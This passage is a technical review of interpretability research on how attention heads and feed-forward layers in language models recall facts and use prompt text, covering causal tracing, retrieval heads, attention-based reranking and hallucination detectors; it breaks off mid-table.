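An intervention on a generative model can test whether attention matters more directly than a correlation can. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. They suspected that these tokens help a model hold on to earlier context. To shift attention towards them, they added a constant to their scores before softmax, in all layers and heads:

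$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \delta_j\right)$$

δ*j* is a fixed number, up to 2, if token *j* is a function token, and 0 otherwise. At the highest setting, mean attention to function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The expected benefit mostly failed to appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but this result rests on only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones.

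Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They checked the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise is also surprisingly small, and they don't explain why. Adding 2 to a function token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, so a head that gave function tokens 20% of its attention should give them about 65%. It's also unclear what behaviour they measured. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but the only percentage they define under that name is the fall in attention with distance.

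A second experiment did measure behaviour. The models read four similar facts about people with invented names and were tested on whether they preferred the right name over the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. When the fact was 10 tokens back, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B both preferred the right name in about 36% of cases. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B did so in 84.0% of cases and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what attention would predict. But by their own measurements, attention falls less with distance in OPT-1.3B (82%) than in LLaMA-3.2-1B (90%), so attention would predict that OPT-1.3B does better.

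Both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. This is the stronger point against using attention to explain their answers, but it isn't clear evidence because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

Another of their results suggests how function tokens might matter without receiving more attention. Inserting commas between content words, roughly where clauses meet, harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the right word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya think a new comma gives the model another hidden state in which to collect information, while a bias only redirects attention to existing hidden states. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so some of the difference may come from placement.

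Raising the scores in every head at once could also hide a useful change in a few heads behind harmful changes in the others. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend intervening on individual heads, but they note that this can mislead too. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

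## Which layers and heads does a model use when it recalls a fact?

In GPT-type models, a stored fact usually becomes available at the last token of the subject's name, where the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers add information about the subject. Attention heads in the middle and upper layers then carry the answer to the end of the prompt, mostly before the last layer. Researchers found this by changing a model's internal values during a run and seeing how the answer changed. The experiments also suggest that many heads contribute to one answer and that the details differ between models.

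### Two ways to intervene

A model that completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown ___" with "Seattle" is recalling a stored fact. It predicts "Seattle" from the final hidden state of "downtown", the last token of the prompt, so information about the Space Needle has to reach that token.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use this prompt to explain causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. In a clean run, they let the model process the prompt normally and save all its hidden states. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, which usually spoils the answer. Then they repeat the corrupted run but restore a single hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If this brings "Seattle" back,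 that hidden state contained information that the answer depends on. For an answer *o*, they calculate:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

For example, if "Seattle" has a probability of 0.30 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.20 after the restoration, the total effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect of that hidden state is 0.15.

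A knockout blocks links between tokens instead. To test whether "downtown" takes information directly from "Space Needle" in layers 20 to 28, researchers set the attention scores between them to minus infinity in every head of those layers. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0 and divides the weight among the remaining tokens. If "Seattle" becomes much less likely, the prediction depended on that link.

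Patching shows where useful information is, while a knockout shows which routes it takes. Neither method is conclusive. For example, if an earlier layer has already copied information about the Space Needle to "in", "downtown" can still get it from that token after the knockout. Researchers usually block several neighbouring layers at once to make this less likely.

### Causal tracing points to the end of the subject's name

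Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. It also had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average effect reached 8.7 points at layer 15.

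They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and of the attention heads separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward blocks and only 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

They also restored a hidden state at the subject while keeping the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted condition. Restoring one of the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Keeping attention in its corrupted condition instead produced no such change. The answer therefore seems to depend on something that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add to the subject's hidden state.

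Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks store the facts and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested the claim about storage by rewriting a feed-forward block so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On 10,000 test cases, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that a feed-forward block can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was there. Hase and colleagues later found that editing layers other than those identified by tracing can also change a fact.

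### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cite this mismatch in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* as their reason for studying how a model retrieves a fact, not only where it stores it. They used GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they chose about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by ___" (Apple).

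#### Feed-forward blocks add information about the subject

Geva and colleagues converted hidden states into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final hidden state. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For each subject, they measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50%, far more than at other positions.

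Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks in the early layers, at this token only, reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off the attention heads reduced it by less than 30%. Like causal tracing, this suggests that feed-forward blocks are important, but it locates much of their effect in lower layers.

The share is a rough measure, because a word from a paragraph about Iron Man may not be a fact about him. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion into tokens is also only approximate before the final layer.

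#### The last token takes in the relation, then the subject

They next used knockouts to find out when the last token collects its information, blocking its attention across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. In the Beats Music example, the last token would therefore collect the information that the question is about ownership before it collects information about Beats Music.

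Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of a prompt lowers the probability no matter what that token is, so part of the drop is unrelated to the subject or the relation. When they left the first token alone, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The likely reason is the attention sink: heads normally put their spare weight on the first token, and when it is blocked, that weight has to go to other tokens. The two peaks remained in both models, so the sink doesn't account for them.

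#### Attention heads extract the answer

To see which part of the model delivers the answer, Geva and colleagues converted the combined output of each layer's attention heads at the last token into token scores. If the top token was the model's final answer, they counted this as an extraction. The table shows the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer:

| What they measured at the last token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
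|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention heads, subject blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention heads, everything except the subject blocked | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Attention heads, attention to itself blocked | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 31.3 | 41.0 |

Attention heads therefore deliver the answer more often than feed-forward blocks do, and they need access to the subject. They also do more than copy the subject's strongest association. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all tokens in the subject's hidden state, but first in the heads' output.

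The 68.2% rate may overstate how often the heads extracted the answer from the subject. GPT-2 XL averaged about two extracting layers per prompt, and the rate fell sharply when the last token couldn't attend to itself. Some later extractions may just repeat an answer that an earlier layer already brought to the last token.

#### Some facts are in the heads' own parameters

Geva and colleagues then asked whether the heads themselves contain facts. A head's value and output matrices together form a fixed map *W*VO from the hidden state it reads to the vector it adds. With *E* as the matrix of the vocabulary's starting vectors, they calculated:

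$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

Each row of *G* shows which tokens the head promotes for a given input token. In the row for "iPod", for example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL has "Apple" among its top tokens. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head had the answer among its top ten tokens for some part of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads had such pairs of subject token and answer, most in layers 24 to 45. Some of the most frequently used heads contain hundreds of pairs, such as Finland and Finnish or Korea and Seoul.

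This finding challenges the view that only feed-forward blocks store facts. But it is an approximation, because in a real run these heads read hidden states to which earlier layers have already added information, not the starting vectors of single tokens.

### Several heads add up to one answer

So far, one extraction step seems to produce the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several components each supply part of it, and that most are insufficient by themselves:

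| Component | Where it attends | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject | Facts about the subject, including irrelevant ones |
| Relation heads | Relation | Many answers of the right type, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many answers of the right type, but especially the correct one |
| Feed-forward blocks at the last token | – | Many answers of the right type, whatever the subject |

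Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to the scores of "Seattle" and "tower", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Seattle", "Chicago" and "Boston". Either group alone leaves a tie. Together they give "Seattle" 4 points and the other three words 2 each, which makes "Seattle" about 7.4 times as likely as each of them after softmax.

This explains why a model's next most likely answers are often of the right type, such as other cities. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads work independently of the subject by patching the most important ones, and the model did no worse on average. However, they studied a small set of facts, and early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

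#### One head that reads out an athlete's sport

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined a much narrower task in more detail. It gave Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and studied how the model predicts whether each one plays baseball, basketball or American football. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of a name at its last token. The feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6 then look up the athlete, and heads in later layers extract the sport. The most important of these heads is in layer 16, about halfway through the model.

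The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple classifier, which they built from this head's value and output matrices and the model's output vectors for the three sports. Without any training, it got 98% of the athletes right, compared with 100% for the original model, because they had chosen only athletes the original model got right. When they applied the same classifier to earlier hidden states, it was about 90% accurate by layer 6.

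This head also works at the athlete's name, where it mostly attends to that same position and adds the sport to the hidden state. Other important heads, including one in layer 21, get much of their information from what this head adds there. An attention map of layer 21 would show weight on the name, but not that a head in layer 16 had already extracted the sport.

### How general is this account?

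The overall pattern appears in newer models too. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that the early layers at the subject and the middle-to-late layers at the last token were important in every language model it tested. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that removing feed-forward blocks affects factual predictions more than removing attention. But other studies disagree about how much the relation, the architecture and the individual layers matter.

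#### Relation tokens also collect possible answers

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing but added the noise to the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, the last relation token mattered most. Up to the middle-to-late layers, its hidden state gradually filled with possible answers of the right type, mainly because of the feed-forward blocks. This fits the relation heads and feed-forward blocks that Chughtai and colleagues described.

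In a prompt like "The mother tongue of Isabelle Breitman is ___", the last relation token, "is", is also the last token of the prompt. The model makes its prediction there, so restoring that token's hidden state in the upper layers is bound to help. This makes the token's importance less surprising, and the build-up of possible answers is the more informative result.

Liu and colleagues also found that treating facts as a property of the subject alone causes problems when editing a model. If researchers edit an early-to-middle feed-forward block so that the model says the footballer Marco Reus is British, it may also give British answers to questions about his wife. Editing a later block at the last relation token caused this error much less often.

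#### Do Qwen models recall facts through attention?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each model. When they restored single components at the last subject token, early feed-forward blocks stood out in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect.

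A second test seemed to contradict this. They restored a hidden state but kept the most important attention or feed-forward layers in their corrupted condition. The table shows how much of the restoration's effect this removed:

| Model | Attention corrupted | Feed-forward blocks corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
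| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its feed-forward blocks about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a corrupted attention layer, so they also set the output of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in Qwen, and they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in its early attention layers.

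The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Early attention also has to combine the parts of a name, as it does in Pythia. Without it, the last token of "Space Needle" would have little information about "Space", so the model couldn't look up the right facts even if they were all stored in feed-forward blocks. Choe and colleagues mention differences in how models split names into tokens as a possible cause, but they don't settle the question.

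The difference doesn't follow model families neatly either. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the last test, but LLaMA-3.1-8B didn't, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Early attention seems to matter more in some models than the GPT-2 studies suggested, but these results don't establish that Qwen stores facts in a different place.

#### Most facts have more than one route

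Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs at the subject. For each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is ___".

The researchers first froze the subject's hidden states at one layer and passed them unchanged to all later layers. On average, LLaMA could already answer correctly with the hidden states from layer 4.6 of 32, and Qwen with those from layer 8.0 of 36. Next, the researchers tested which of the earlier layers were necessary by feeding the other layers hidden states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers. In 33% of cases for LLaMA and 79% for Qwen, the model could skip at least one layer between the ones it needed.

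In over 80% of cases, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. Knocking out one route can therefore understate its importance, as can happen when two heads do the same job. The researchers caution that the model may not use these alternative routes in ordinary runs.

The subject's finished hidden state often wasn't enough on its own. When all the later layers received it but the earlier layers received information about the wrong person, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In those cases, later tokens apparently also need information from the subject in earlier layers, so there may be no single layer where the fact moves from the subject to later tokens.

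#### From the request to the answer

Wei, Fang and colleagues tried to separate information about what a question asks for from the answer itself. In *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), they asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt for two countries. They removed the part of the difference that reflects the continent, and used the direction *r* of what remained to change the request:

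$$h' = h - 2\alpha r$$

Here *h* is the hidden state and α is its distance along *r* from the midpoint between the two countries. Subtracting 2α*r* moves the hidden state to the other country's side, as if the question had been about China. In some layers, this changed both the answer and the information about the continent in later layers, while the answer was still forming. This is fairly direct evidence that the request helps retrieve the fact, as the three-step account implies.

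In a related test with two countries in the prompt, the models depended less on the request in later layers but still depended on the answer. The timing varied between models. Gemma's two stages partly overlapped, and Wei and colleagues found no sustained range of layers in Llama where changing the request had a clear effect. They tested only the relation between countries and continents, so the results may differ for other facts.

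### Heads change roles during training

Even within one model, the heads that help with a fact don't stay the same during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, traced 160 facts through 40 stages in the training of OLMo-7B and through the finished model. They used a method based on ALTI to find which heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to each token, and sorted these components by how specialised they were:

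| Attention heads | After 20 billion tokens of training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Used for answers to one type of question | 8 | 78 |
| Used for individual answers only | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so about 60% were still inactive for these facts at the end.

General heads kept their role from one stage to the next 95% of the time, but heads for individual answers did so only 48% of the time. At the last stage before the finished model, the overlap between its answer-specific heads and those of the finished model was still only about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of high turnover, but most of the training happened between those two points, which came after 838 billion and 2.7 trillion tokens.

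Feed-forward blocks looked much more stable, perhaps partly because the method treats each block as a single unit and uses a stricter threshold for it. A block could keep its general role while many of the individual facts inside it move. The results for attention heads give reason not to assume that a head found in one version of a model does the same job in another.

### What an attention map leaves out

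The way heads add up their contributions shows what is missing from an attention map. If *i* is the last token of the prompt, a head's contribution from token *j* to the score of answer *a* is roughly:

$$\alpha_{ij}\,(w_a \cdot u_j)$$

The vector *u*j is what the head can carry over from token *j*, and *w*a is the vector the model's output step uses for the answer. The formula leaves out a rescaling step and any effect through later layers. The attention map contains only the first factor, α*ij*, which shows where the information came from.

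Suppose two heads both give "Needle" a weight of 0.6. If *w*a · *u*j for "Seattle" is 5 in one head and 0.1 in the other, the heads add 3 and 0.06 to the score for "Seattle". Their attention maps show the same weight on "Needle", but only the first contributes much to the answer. The difference comes from the heads' value and output matrices and from what the feed-forward blocks had already added to the hidden state at "Needle".

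A useful head can also attend to tokens other than the subject. For example, a relation head that attends to "downtown" helps the model produce "Seattle" by making cities more likely. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained classifiers to identify the relation from the vectors that individual heads add just before a model writes the object. The classifiers chose the right relation out of five in about 90% of cases when the vectors included contributions from all tokens, but in only about 65% when they included only the contribution from the subject's last token. These scores measure what the heads' vectors contain, not what the model uses, but they suggest that a map of attention to the subject covers only part of recall.

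### Is the last layer where extraction happens?

Models usually retrieve facts before the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, most of the heads that Geva and colleagues linked to specific facts are in layers 24 to 45 of 48. In Pythia 2.8B, the most important head for recalling an athlete's sport is about halfway through the model. Experiments that blocked attention in GPT-2 XL are consistent with this, but they blocked nine layers at a time, so they can't identify a single layer that extracts the fact. The answer has often reached the last token before the last layer, though that layer can still strengthen or correct it.

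This is compatible with Wallat and colleagues' finding that stored facts are easiest to decode at the end of BERT, because a model may retrieve an answer several layers before it becomes readable at the gap. But none of the interventions here used BERT, so they don't show which of its layers extract facts.

Wang and colleagues read attention only from layer 48, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, and leave out most of the heads that seem to supply the model's stored facts. Their method, MAMA, extracts facts stated in the input text, so its success with the last layer is not evidence that stored facts pass through that layer's attention.

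## Which layers and heads are worth reading in current language models?

In current language models, a few well-chosen attention heads, or a learned weight for each head, are usually a better guide to how the model uses a text than a plain mean over all heads. None of the comparisons from 2024 to 2026 favours the last layer alone, though few tested it separately. They cover tasks such as finding the passage that answers a question, tracing an answer to its source and detecting claims that the text doesn't support. In most of these tasks the relevant facts are in the prompt, so the results show how models use a given text, not how they recall stored facts.

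### Retrieval heads copy words from a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. For the needle-in-a-haystack test, they hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a recommendation that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in good weather.

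While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if it gives its largest weight to that same token in the needle. With *k* as the needle's tokens and *g*h as the tokens that head *h* gets credit for, the score is:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1.

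Only about 3% to 6% of the heads reached this threshold in models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the original (correlations above 0.8), so a list of heads should remain useful after further training. The list won't apply to another family, because correlations between families were below 0.1.

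A high score only shows that a head attends to the word the model is about to write. To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues switched them off. Without the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100, while switching off random heads had a much weaker effect. With some of the heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and with all of them off it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

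The effect was much weaker when the model didn't need the text. Mistral-7B lost up to 23.1% of its F1 on questions about recent news articles, but hardly anything on benchmark questions that it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning first, switching off retrieval heads lowered its accuracy on the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from stored knowledge, while written reasoning requires the model to look back at the question and its own earlier steps. But the benchmarks included maths problems, which a model of this size probably rarely solves without written steps, so it may also have had little accuracy to lose when answering directly.

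A fixed set of heads can miss some that matter only for certain inputs. In a version of Llama-2-7B for long texts, only 12 heads were active in every test, and weaker heads responded to particular words or contexts. The score also counts only exact copying. If a passage says that Dylan writes songs and the model answers "songwriter", the score of the head that attended to the passage doesn't increase. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a follow-up on improving retrieval heads, still describes the same detection rule.

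### Sixteen heads ranked passages better than all heads

Search engines often retrieve many passages and then rank them again with a slower, more accurate method. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) does the second step by adding up the attention from the question to each passage over all heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, use the same kind of sum but keep only 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or 1% to 2% of the total. For a question *q*, a passage *d* and a head *h*, the score is:

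$$s_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

If a question's two tokens give a passage 0.30 and 0.10 of their weight, the passage scores the average, 0.20. Both methods then subtract the score that the passage gets when the question is just "N/A". If that score is 0.15, the passage ends up with 0.05. Another passage that scores 0.12 with the real question and 0.02 with "N/A" ends up with 0.10 and ranks higher. The subtraction should remove weight that a passage attracts for reasons unrelated to the question, such as its length or position.

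To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues need questions whose relevant passages are known, but they don't need the answers. They keep the heads that give those passages the most weight and call them query-focused heads. For one task, 70 examples were enough.

They compared four sets of heads on two tasks. The search scores measure how well the relevant passages rank among the top ten, averaged over several collections with the passages in random order. The chat scores give the percentage of relevant messages that the method found in long conversations:

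| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B, search | Llama-3.1-8B, chats | Qwen-2.5-7B, search | Qwen-2.5-7B, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 retrieval heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Selecting heads beats using all of them in every comparison, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, ranking with all heads scores 78.2 on the chats with Llama, and query-focused heads score 77.0 with Qwen. Those figures reduce the advantage over all heads from about 12 to 7 points for Llama and from 16 to 10 for Qwen. The advantage also depends on the order of the passages. With passages ordered by an ordinary keyword search, selection improved Llama-3.1-8B's average search score by only 1.2 points.

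Most of the improvement over retrieval heads on Llama's search task came from the new scoring rule. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the old needle test, the search score rose from 43.4 to 46.8, and realistic questions added only another 0.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rules shared only 8 of their top 32 heads. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads left the model almost unable to find the needle, while switching off the 32 retrieval heads did much less damage. So the heads that were better for ranking also mattered more to the model, even on the test Wu and colleagues had used to find retrieval heads.

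On the chats, using all heads found 78.2% of the relevant messages with Llama-3.1-8B but only 45.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The share found using query-focused heads fell less, from 85.6% to 77.5%. Zhang and colleagues say their method generally improves with model size, and it did on a task about checking claims against books, but not on this one.

A head can score well under their rule without distinguishing the right passage from a misleading one. If it gives each 0.4 of its weight, it scores high but doesn't help rank them. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) therefore also penalises attention to similar but irrelevant passages, and reports better rankings than earlier attention-based methods. *HeadRank* (2026) builds on this rule and favours heads that concentrate their weight over those that spread it widely.

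### A learned weight for every head

Instead of keeping some heads and dropping the rest, Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, scores each source (a token or sentence in the prompt) by its influence on the generated text. With *a*ℓh(*s*) as the attention that the generated text gives source *s* in head *h* of layer ℓ, the score is:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

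Using the same positive value for every coefficient θ would be equivalent to taking the plain mean. AT2 learns the coefficients by blocking attention to about half of the sources, chosen at random, and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring the sources of a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

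One example shows why heads shouldn't all count equally. Given a report on an American football game, Phi-3.5-mini wrote that Neil Rackers made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly these three numbers in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to unrelated words, and the mean over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

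Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources. AT2 did better than mean attention and gradients, and about as well as a method that makes many separate removals for every new answer. The coefficients worked about equally well when they came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task itself. The advantage also held for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, when the sources included its own written reasoning.

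Mean attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In earlier work on tracing answers to their sources, it performed nearly as well as removal-based methods for some models but not for others. A good result for mean attention in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it was trained on the effects of removing sources, while the plain mean had no training. Another experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They took HotpotQA questions that need information from two passages, kept only the passages with the highest scores, and had the models answer again. Removing the other passages improved the answers, and AT2 worked better than mean attention for choosing which ones to remove. They didn't test the last layer by itself, or whether a small selection of heads would do as well as a coefficient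 for every head.

### Some heads attend less to the text when a claim is supported

A model with the right passage in its prompt can still write something that the passage doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, detect such claims from how much each head attends to the passage compared with the text the model has just written. They take the average weight per token for each part, Ā, and calculate the lookback ratio:

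$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{passage}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{passage}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a passage of 100 tokens and 40% to 20 new tokens. The averages per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.23, even though the passage gets most of the attention. The formula also doesn't exclude attention sinks, so if the first token of the prompt counts as part of the passage, an idle head may appear to use the passage.

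LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of text yields 1,024 ratios, and a simple classifier learns a coefficient for each. GPT-4o created the training labels by marking the unsupported parts of the model's summaries and answers. Its labels matched human judgments on 97% of a sample of 70.

The researchers trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the other, and then repeated this with fewer heads. The scores are AUROC values, which give the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random supported stretch above a random unsupported one. Guessing would score 50:

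| Heads used | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients, positive or negative | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 10 with the largest coefficients, positive or negative | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| 100 with the most positive coefficients | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| 100 with the most negative coefficients | 74.4 | 73.0 |

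A tenth of the heads gives nearly the full result, but only if it includes heads with positive coefficients and heads with negative ones. More attention to the passage is a sign that the claim is supported if the head's coefficient is positive, and unsupported if it is negative. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the new text consistent with itself. A plain mean of the ratios would partly cancel these opposite signals, although the researchers didn't test one.

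With all heads, the classifier did about as well as classifiers trained on hidden states. But these scores apply only when someone has already marked which stretch of text to check. When the classifier had to judge every window of eight tokens, its score fell to about 66. It still helped choose among possible continuations. Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight versions of each short stretch and kept the one with the best score, which raised the share of correct summaries on another dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

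A detector like this depends on the heads of the model it was trained on. To apply it to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Chuang and colleagues had to estimate the smaller model's ratios from those of the larger one. The transferred detectors scored 73.5 and 78.2, compared with 84.0 and 84.3 for detectors trained on the larger model itself. *LEMON* (2026) addresses this problem with a detector that learns from whole attention maps and is meant to work on new models without retraining.

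### Learned combinations of all layers beat any single layer

Chuang and colleagues also trained detectors on four layers at a time:

| Layers | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| 5–8 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| 9–12 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| 13–16 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| 17–20 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| 21–24 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| 25–28 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
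| 29–32 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| All 32 | 85.3 | 82.0 |

Among the groups of four layers, the middle ones did best, and the last four layers scored 11 to 19 points below all layers combined. A classifier that uses all layers has eight times as many inputs as one that uses four, which could explain some of its advantage. But the 100 heads with the largest coefficients, chosen from all layers, also beat every group of four layers, even though each group has 128 heads. So using heads from different depths seems to help.

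#### A plain sum reverses the result

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, make the most useful comparison for choosing between one layer and all of them. They tried to detect wrong answers, mostly to questions without a passage, so many of the errors concern stored facts. One of the signals they tested is the logarithm of an attention map's determinant. In a GPT-type model, this depends only on how much weight each token gives itself:

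$$\log \det A = \sum_i \log \alpha_{ii}$$

An earlier method simply adds up this number over the heads. Binkowski and colleagues compared it with a classifier that learns from each head's number separately. These are the AUROC scores, as percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions. "Best layer" is the highest score among the 32 single layers:

| Questions | Plain sum, best layer | Plain sum, all layers | Learned, best layer | Learned, all layers |
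|---|---|---|---|---|
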